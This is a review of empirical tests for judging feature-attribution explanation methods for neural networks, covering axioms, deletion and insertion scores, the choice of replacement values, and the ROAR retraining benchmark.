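# Empirical tests for judging AI explanation methods, and their limitations

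## Why explanations have no answer key, and how tests came to stand in for one

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to establish why a model produced a given output. Deep neural networks hold millions of learned numbers, and nobody can find the reason just by reading them. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a model and one of its outputs and return an account of why the model produced it. One large family, feature attributions, gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its importance to the output. For an image, these numbers form a second image called an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map or heatmap. Engineers use attributions to debug models, and others hope to use them to satisfy regulators or uncover bias.

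An image classifier is easy to mark because a person has already labeled each test photograph, and researchers can compare the classifier's labels with those. They can't mark an explanation this way, because nobody knows the model's reasons beforehand. Instead, they use indirect tests, and every test depends on an assumption about how a good explanation would behave.

### One photograph, three maps

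In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran several explanation methods on a single decision by Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. The input was a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. The gradient method produced a noisy scatter of dots, Guided Backpropagation produced something close to a line drawing of the bird, and Grad-CAM produced a coarse patch without detail.

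The network may have relied on scattered pixels, so the line drawing isn't necessarily the most accurate explanation just because it looks most like a bird. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *SmoothGrad* with a photograph of a gazelle, for which the gradient gave a noisy map that only roughly matched the animal. The map may have been accurate because the stray pixels were central to the network's decision, or the gradient may be a poor measure of importance and the noise came from the method. They conceded that one cannot tell which in advance.

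In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) describe four possible cases, using another bird as the example. If the map highlights the bird, either the model used the bird and the method reported this correctly, or the model used something else and the method highlighted the bird anyway. If the map highlights the background, either the method has exposed a real fault in the model, or the model is sound and the method has failed. A viewer who goes by what looks sensible reaches the right conclusion only in the first case, where the model and the method both work.

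### The methods

The gradient map is the oldest and simplest of the methods that recur in this literature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network's score S is far from linear, but near any one image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

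S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The map shows the size of each entry of w, which is how fast the score would change if the corresponding pixel changed slightly. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

SmoothGrad is a remedy for noisy gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues make copies of an image, add fresh random noise to each, and average the copies' gradient maps. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range looked best to them, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference. They argue that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart, so a local average should mean more than the value at one point.

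Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient as usual but also sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU as the gradient passes backward, so that only positive influences remain. *Grad-CAM* (2016) takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of detected patterns, rather than the pixels. It works on any convolutional network without retraining.

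The gradient has another weakness, saturation: a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero, because the score has levelled off. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by starting at a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and accumulates the gradients along the way. For feature i of a model F, the attribution is

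(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets out layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score, rather than its gradient, backwards through the layers. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units below it. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, states that the relevances in every layer must add up to the original score. LRP is a family of methods because there are several formulas for dividing the relevance.

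Shapley-value methods come from game theory and treat features as players in a team, with the model's score as the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is how much the score changes when that feature joins, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. There are n! orders for n features, which is too many to compute for even a small image of 10,000 pixels, so practical versions approximate the average.

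Researchers chose among these methods largely by eye. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images to see whether the highlights fell on the object. They also checked, on separate pictures that each held objects of at least two classes, whether the map for one class favoured the right object. A map for "monkey", for example, should favour the monkey over a spoon beside it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it". *Grad-CAM* reports a pointing test and segmentation results, so *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) goes too far in saying that none of the post-2013 gradient-based methods above had a quantitative evaluation at the start. But such results measure whether a map falls where a person had decided it should.

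### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating the two, often without saying which they were measuring. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a developer trains a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, and attaches it to a classifier. The generator's explanations will read well, but nothing makes them reflect the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation of that prediction, may act on the explanation.

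Jacovi and Goldberg also use a thought experiment to argue against treating people's success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. Imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. The system is useful even though its highlights are false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should not be measured by human judgements of quality or by human labels of what the model should have used. People who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

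The argument rules out the most obvious candidate for an answer key without providing a replacement. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem. Researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

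### Axioms on paper

Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of mixed up artefacts from altering the data, flaws in the model and flaws in the explanation method. So they tried to replace experiments with axioms, which are formal properties, stated in advance, that every acceptable method must have.

*Sensitivity* requires that if an input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ too, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this test for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and x gets zero attribution even though it alone caused the change. Guided Backpropagation fails for a similar reason.

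*Implementation invariance* requires a method to give identical attributions for two networks that produce the same output on every input, even if their internal structures differ. LRP violates this requirement.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. An insurer dividing a predicted premium among a customer's attributes would want this, since otherwise part of the premium would go unexplained.

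Their two-feature example shows that completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it. Let the model be F = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Suppose x₁ is the number of bicycle frames in a workshop, x₂ the number of pairs of wheels, and F the number of bicycles the workshop can finish. With one frame and three pairs of wheels it can finish one bicycle, so a complete method must assign credits that add up to 1. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because frames are scarcer than pairs of wheels all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and only more frames would raise the output. The Shapley value gives (½, ½), because it averages over the two orders in which the parts can be added. If the frame is added first, the output rises only when the wheels are added, so the wheels get the credit. If the wheels are added first, the frame gets it.

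Both answers are complete, and both methods satisfy the other axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called a preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective". Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. Sensitivity applies only where a single feature differs, and implementation invariance excludes methods that depend on a network's wiring but does not narrow down the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues did prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that uses a single path from baseline to input and treats interchangeable features alike. But if averaging over several paths is allowed, the Shapley value also qualifies.

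The axioms also do not determine which baseline to use. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even where the model has correctly recognised a black ball. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists five such choices behind attribution methods: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare against, which path to follow, which neighbourhood of the input counts as local, and what quantity to pass back through the network. SHAP values depend on the first of these. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one solution has their desired properties, but the proof does not specify what the model outputs when some features are missing. One can fill in the missing features with values from a reference set regardless of the features that are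 present, or only with values that typically accompany them. The two approaches generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, make the opposite complaint, that the axioms are too strict. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions) and give zero to any feature the model ignores. For a smooth model, every such method equals the gradient times the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the size of that remainder. The two complaints are compatible. On a nearly linear model, the axioms push all methods towards the same answer, but that answer was hardly in dispute. Where a model bends sharply,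 as min does, the remainder can be large, and it differs from method to method.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Explanations Explain?* that even when a method is proven to satisfy an axiom, in practice the software often runs an approximation that doesn't. They therefore test compliance by experiment, which brings back the kind of evidence the axioms were meant to replace.

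### From axioms to tests

Most of the field went on experimenting, and came to treat some experiments as axioms. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, remark that several works propose "axioms" or "unit tests" that must hold universally for a method to count as valid. They include the randomisation test, which scrambles a model's weights and checks that the explanation changes. Such a test can be called a de facto axiom, meaning an empirical test that the field treats as a requirement for good explanations without arguing for the assumption behind it. That assumption is harder to dispute than a written axiom because readers have to infer it from the test procedure.

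Jacovi and Goldberg did some of that work. They found three assumptions beneath the tests of faithfulness then in use, and they did not endorse them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

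None of these assumptions is safe. Two computer programs can sort every list identically using different procedures. This counts against the assumption about matching predictions, and also against implementation invariance if an explanation is supposed to describe the procedure. Khakzar and colleagues give a counterexample to independence in which an image contains the same decisive feature twice, and either copy is enough for the output. Removing one copy doesn't change the output, so a removal test rates each copy as having no importance, although the output depends on having at least one.

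How much a weak assumption matters depends on how researchers use the test. They can use it as a filter to rule out methods, which is how Adebayo and colleagues presented their randomisation test. If an explanation stays the same under a change that ought to matter for the task, they wrote, "we can safely reject the method". This use assumes only that no good explanation would fail the test. Passing shows only that a method doesn't have the particular fault being tested for.

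Researchers also use tests as scores, to rank methods against each other. This requires much more of a test, because a better score must then mean a better explanation at every point on the scale. Binder and colleagues accept that a good attribution should depend on the model's learned weights, but they deny that a larger change in the attribution after those weights are randomised marks a better method. They also note that ablation tests, which remove what an explanation highlights and measure how the output changes, rank some of the same methods very differently.

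Researchers can also design new methods to score well on a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that once researchers have formalised a proxy for explanation quality, they are left with an optimisation problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take a step in this direction by working out how to choose attributions that optimise an evaluation metric. If a method was designed to do well on a test, its good result is weak evidence of faithfulness unless the link between the test and faithfulness has independent support.

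### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim also introduced the usual classification of tests, based on who takes part and what task they do. Application-grounded tests have real users do real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanations. For these tests, they recommend a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by other people help. Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks that lay participants can do. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and compute a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses.

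The last kind is cheap and quick, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. This is feasible for some proxies. For example, an experiment can test whether people find shorter explanations easier to follow. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all. If they are right, asking people which explanations are good cannot validate a proxy for faithfulness, and its justification has to come from somewhere else. Many such proxies have been used without any justification, which is largely how de facto axioms arise.

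Researchers have nonetheless proposed many such proxies. Dembinsky and colleagues examined 1,459 papers on tests without human participants and kept 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of an existing one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the reviewers sorted into 41 groups. More groups are meant to measure faithfulness (which the review calls fidelity) than any other property, 18 of them directly and 3 in part. The median group draws on five publications, eight groups draw on only one each, and a few are very large.

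| What the metrics in the group do | Publications |
|---|---|
| Compare explanations with annotated or synthetic ground truth | 119 |
| Alter the features an explanation ranks highly and watch the output | 75 |
| Measure the size of the explanation | 51 |
| Time the computation | 34 |
| Compare with a model whose workings are transparent | 12 |
| Retrain the model and evaluate again | 10 |
| Randomise the model's weights | 5 |
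| Randomise the training data | 2 |

The figures count the publications that proposed each test, so they can understate how widely a test is used. Only five publications proposed weight randomisation, yet Binder and colleagues complain that researchers often treat it as the sole criterion for keeping or discarding a method. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good. A score is therefore usually meaningful only when compared with another method's score on the same test, with the same model and data.

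## Deleting what the explanation highlights

Ablation tests assume that if one patch of a photograph made a classifier answer "goldfish", covering that patch should reduce the classifier's confidence more than covering another patch would. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a general procedure for colour images, and many later tests change only a step or two of it.

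### Region perturbation

The procedure for one image and one attribution map runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into small squares and rank them by the importance the map gives them.
2. Record the model's score for the class it predicted on the intact image.
3. Replace the top-ranked square with random pixel values and record the score again.
4. Continue down the ranking for L steps, leaving the earlier squares replaced.
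5. Average the drops in score over all the steps, and then over all the images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here f is the class score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A larger AOPC means the score fell sooner, which Samek and colleagues take as a sign of a better map.

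Suppose an image has only two squares, A and B, and the intact image scores 0.9. Replacing A lowers the score to 0.5, and replacing B as well lowers it to 0.2. The drops from the intact score are 0, 0.4 and 0.7, and their average, the AOPC, is 0.37. Replacing B first gives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, drops of 0, 0.1 and 0.7, and an AOPC of 0.27. So a map that ranks A first gets a higher AOPC than one that ranks B first. Only the order counts, so a map that gives A and B importances of 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same AOPC as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

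Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397 (the last two contain photographs of scenes). In each image they replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, which together covered 15.7 per cent of the image. They repeated the process ten times to even out the random pixel values. They compared LRP, the gradient map (which they call a sensitivity heatmap) and deconvolution, an older method that sends a network's activations backwards to the pixels and discards negative signals. As a control, they also replaced squares in random order.

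LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. The gradient map did worse than random ordering on SUN397. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the classifier, which was trained on MIT Places. SUN397 images differ from MIT Places images, so the gradient describes how the score responds to small changes in a region of input space where the network had little training.

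The five researchers who devised the test were all among the six people who had introduced LRP. They anticipated the objection that the test artificially favours their method, and replied that it assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by relevance, and makes no use of LRP's rule that relevance must add up from layer to layer. They also thought their choice of classifiers put LRP at a slight disadvantage. Their reply is fair on that point, since nothing in the AOPC formula copies LRP. But Samek and colleagues also say that the gradient shows something different, which is how small changes to a picture would raise or lower the network's score for "car". Replacing whole squares with noise is a poor way to test that, so the gradient's low score is weaker evidence against it than the ranking suggests.

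### Deletion, insertion and their relatives

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two versions that researchers now use most for images. For the deletion score, they set pixels to zero in order of importance until none are left, plot the class probability against the fraction removed, and take the area under the curve. With L equal steps this is approximately

Deletion = (1/L) × Σₖ₌₁ᴸ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

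and a lower value is better. AOPC is the intact score minus the average score along the way, so if the steps and replacement values are the same, the two measures rank maps of a given image identically. For the insertion score, the tester starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the most important pixels first. If z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the blurred copy after k restorations, then

Insertion = (1/L) × Σₖ₌₁ᴸ f(z⁽ᵏ⁾)

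and a higher value is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used both scores to support their own explanation method, also called RISE. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. RISE dims thousands of random sets of pixels to zero and gives more importance to pixels that were visible when the class score stayed high. This procedure closely resembles the deletion test, on which RISE outperformed both other methods.

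A tester can also remove the least important pixels first. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write this as

Deletion, least relevant first = (1/L) × Σₖ₌₁ᴸ f(x⁽⁻ᵏ⁾)

where x⁽⁻ᵏ⁾ is the image without its k least important parts. Here a high value is better, because the model should hold on to its answer while unimportant material disappears. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, prove that this is equivalent to inserting the most important parts first, provided the replacement values match. An image with only its top ten patches restored is the same image as one from which everything else has gone.

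*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion tests favour spread-out maps, which bring in more secondary evidence early on, while deletion tests favour sharp ones. It uses this difference to explain why RISE does so well at insertion and the paper's own method, HSIC, leads at deletion.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a pair of measures for a rationale, meaning a set of words that an explanation picks out as the grounds for a prediction. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

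Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the rationale should weaken the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the rationale alone should support the prediction. When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results.

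DeYoung and colleagues also published scores for random word rankings, which provide a baseline for judging the other scores. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and random ranking scored 0.058, while their sufficiency scores were 0.093 and 0.330. On long articles about clinical trials, where the model itself performed poorly, no method scored above 0.046 for comprehensiveness, and random ranking scored −0.001. The researchers did not claim that these were the best possible measures, and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

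All the measures so far use only the ranking or selection of features. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the attribution values themselves. The tester draws a random change I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change in output that the attributions Φ predict with the change that occurs:

Infidelity = E[ (IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

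A lower infidelity score is better. The tester has to choose how to draw the perturbation I, and Yeh and colleagues prove that this choice determines which explanation scores best. If I is a tiny change to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient. If I sets one feature at a time to zero, the best is occlusion, which scores each feature by how much the model's output drops when that feature alone is removed. If I removes random groups of features with a certain weighting, the best is the Shapley value. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, since one formula covers many methods. It also means that infidelity cannot settle which of these methods is right, because each is best under a different perturbation.

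### When removal misses the evidence

All these measures assume that a feature's importance is the effect of removing it. This assumption fails when the evidence is duplicated, as in Khakzar and colleagues' image with two copies of the decisive feature. For example, if a model outputs max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two features, and the input is (1, 1), the output is 1. Replacing either feature with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0.

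The standard scores handle this case badly, each in its own way:

- **AOPC.** The outputs along the way are 1, 1 and 0 whichever feature goes first, so both orderings score 0.33. The test cannot distinguish an explanation that credits both features from one that credits x₁ alone.
- **Comprehensiveness and sufficiency.** The rationale {x₁} has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible here, and a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible here.
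- **Infidelity.** If the tester removes one feature at a time, the attributions (0, 0) are perfect and (½, ½) has an error of ¼. If the tester removes both together, (½, ½) is perfect and (0, 0) has an error of 1.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove more generally that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful leaves open what it is meant to convey about the model, so testers have to justify their choice of measure by how the explanation will be used. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. If a model rejects an applicant on two grounds, either of which would have been enough, removing them one at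 a time identifies neither. That is the right result for an applicant who asks which single change would have helped, since none would have, but an applicant who asks for the reasons should be told both.

Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy. Samek and colleagues found that explanation methods beat random ordering by much less on the two scene collections than on ImageNet, and suggested that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. If so, a small lead over random ordering may be due as much to the images as to the quality of the explanations.

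The model's structure also limits the scores it can produce. If the example used min instead of max, the output would need both features. The outputs would become 1, 0 and 0, and AOPC would be 0.67 for either ordering, twice its value for max. No explanation could change either score. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows this with toy models and concludes that comparing AOPC between models can be misleading, since each model has its own lower and upper limits. The paper proposes rescaling the score by those limits, which takes considerable computation. The same problem affects a smaller experiment by Samek and colleagues, in which AOPC rose as a network's accuracy improved during training. They took this as a sign that better networks yield better maps, but the range of possible scores may also have shifted.

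### What to put in the gap

Most image networks accept only inputs of a fixed size, so a tester cannot cut a region out and must replace it with something. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring removes little information. They also note that if the tester restores an oval patch onto a plain grey canvas, the classifier may mistake it for a balloon. They chose a constant value for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion, and reported that the blurred canvas gave every method a higher score.

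In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 with 11 replacement values, including black, the mean colour, added noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking depended heavily on which value they used. The insertion ranking was steadier, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the model's responses to them are hard to interpret.

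Picard and colleagues also proved that the problem arises in linear models, whose weights are visible. Take f = x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (10, 1). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 10 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2, so x₁ is more important. If the tester instead adds random noise of the same size to each feature, the noise in x₂ moves the output twice as far as the noise in x₁, so x₂ is more important. They show that with zero as the replacement value, the best methods are occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. With added uniform noise, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The model is the same in both tests, so the best methods differ only because the replacement value does.

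Wang and Wang give measurements for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Their score is the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve, so higher is better.

| Method | Black (zero) | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Bottleneck Attribution | 8.13 | 9.20 | 9.20 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 7.63 | 9.83 | 10.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.55 | 9.82 | 9.81 |
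| RISE | 7.43 | 10.65 | 10.65 |
| Gradient | 7.05 | 8.91 | 8.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.64 | 8.48 | 8.47 |

Of the eight methods Wang and Wang tested on AlexNet, Information Bottleneck Attribution ranks first with black and fifth with the mean colour, while RISE ranks fifth with black and first with the mean colour. But across six networks, they found that the replacement value made little difference to the best attainable score when they removed large square patches rather than single pixels. On ResNet-18, for instance, Grad-CAM leads the existing methods under all three replacements. Large patches seem to reduce the problem, but the AlexNet rankings show that they don't always remove it.

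The same difficulty arises in tables of data, where the replacement is usually an average. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a model that predicts death within fifteen years. They computed one set of attributions by comparing older men with the general population and another by comparing them with other older men. The ablation test replaced values with the average for older men, and the second set did clearly better. Chen and colleagues chose that replacement because they wanted to know what matters for an older man relative to his peers, whereas the population average would have tested what matters relative to the general population.

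A neutral replacement would avoid these problems, but it is hard to find one. Picard and colleagues gave networks images containing only the replacement value, and for most replacements the networks still confidently predicted some class. A network can therefore treat a grey rectangle as evidence, even though it looks empty to a person. Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model can leave the original evidence in the picture. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose computing an image for each network that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer to zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and staying close to familiar images than the 11 standard choices did, though the resulting image differs greatly between networks.

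### Optimising the score

AOPC and deletion depend only on the order of removal, so a tester can search for the best order directly, without an explanation method. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can take at most L! different values for a text of L words, and that a standard search procedure finds a nearly optimal ranking.

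Wang and Wang did the same for images. They divided each picture into 49 patches and repeatedly tried swapping two patches in an initial ordering, keeping the swaps that improved the score and occasionally one that didn't. To check the result, they used a coarser grid of 16 patches, small enough to try every possible set of patches at each step, and found almost no gap between their orderings and the theoretical limit. On ResNet-18 with black patches, the optimised orderings scored 31.69, compared with 16.24 for Grad-CAM, the best existing method.

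Some of these winning orderings are poor explanations. When Wang and Wang optimised only for removing the most relevant patches first, the search found patches whose removal quickly destroyed the prediction. But removing the lowest-ranked patches first also made the prediction collapse, so they concluded that these patches were "not really unimportant", as they should have been in a good ranking. This is partly because the score averages the class probability as patches are removed. Once that probability is close to zero, the order of the remaining patches hardly affects the score, so the bottom half of a winning ranking can be nearly arbitrary. The problem grew worse with smaller patches, where deleting a few scattered pieces is enough to make an image unrecognisable to the network. Orderings optimised for removing the least relevant patches first held up much better under both tests, so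 Wang and Wang recommend using the score for that direction, or the difference between the two scores.

Researchers disagree about what follows. Wang and Wang still call their optimised orderings faithful, because the orderings record exactly how the model responds to deletion, but they also ask of any such optimum, "is that the desired explanation?" Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, think it is not. They take the result to show that a sequence can maximise the change in prediction without serving the purpose of explanation, which is to reflect the model's behaviour. Both readings depend on the premise about removal. Anyone who defines importance as the effect of deletion has to accept the optimised ordering, including its arbitrary lower half, as the best explanation available. Rejecting that ordering means wanting something from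 an explanation that the score does not measure. The result also matters when methods score close together. On ResNet-18, Grad-CAM scored 16.24 and Information Bottleneck Attribution 15.92, but 31.69 is attainable, so the small gap is weak evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful.

### The case for ablation tests

The best argument for deletion tests is that they examine the model itself. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A test that compares the explanation with a box drawn around the car would penalise it for correctly highlighting the road. In a deletion test, the explanation gets credit for highlighting the road if removing the road lowers the classifier's score. No person has to mark the right answer, and the test works equally well when the classifier is wrong, because it measures the score for the class the model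 predicted.

Deletion tests also take little compute. Gevaert and colleagues note that the compute grows only with the number of steps, each of which takes one run of the model. Cai and colleagues, who are critical of such tests, acknowledge that the tests need explanations only for the test images or even a sample of them, whereas methods that retrain the model need explanations for the whole dataset.

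Researchers can also limit the damage from unnatural images. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15 per cent of the pixels, as in the original experiment, so the picture stays fairly close to the real one. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. Picard and colleagues found that most of the deletion score comes from the early steps, where the images still resemble those the network was trained on. They think deletion could be reliable if someone found a replacement value that removes information cleanly.

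These precautions reduce the uncertainty but do not eliminate it. When the score falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar holes in the picture, and the curve looks the same in both cases. Retraining the network on pictures with holes would make them familiar. Gevaert and colleagues reject this remedy because a retrained network can learn to use other parts of the image, so the test would measure what the data contain instead of what the original model relied on.

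## Removing features and retraining the model

The holes that ablation tests leave in a picture cause a distribution shift, meaning that the model is tested on inputs that differ from those it was trained on. This was the main objection to ablation tests in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018).

In the experiment, a ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each picture reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. New networks of the same design, trained on pictures damaged in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information a network needs to name the object, and most of the original drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with damaged pictures. An ablation test without retraining would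 have attributed the whole drop to lost information.

### The ROAR protocol

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. For one explanation method, it works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scoring t per cent of pixels with the mean colour.
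4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and record its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for t = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, training five networks at each level and averaging their accuracies.

Lower accuracy after retraining counts in the explanation method's favour, since it suggests that the method found the informative pixels. The new networks are trained on images that contain the mean-colour filler, so the filler is no longer unfamiliar input when they are tested.

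The experiment covered 18 explanation methods on three image collections: ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). Hooker and colleagues also ran a version that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. They built 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. As controls, they added two methods that rank pixels without using the model, one at random and the other with a Sobel filter, which detects edges.

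They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, generated by

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label depending on whether z > 0.

Here z, η and ε are random. The vector a is non-zero only in its first four entries, so only four features carry information about the label. The vector d spreads the same noise η over all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in what they considered the worst order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until 75 per cent of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

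### What ROAR found

The table gives accuracy in per cent after removing 90 per cent of the pixels. The methods in the last two rows start from plain gradients.

| Basis for removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random ranking | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
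| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. When the 90 per cent of pixels it ranked highest were removed from Food 101 images, the retrained model still reached 83.14 per cent accuracy, barely below the result for intact images.

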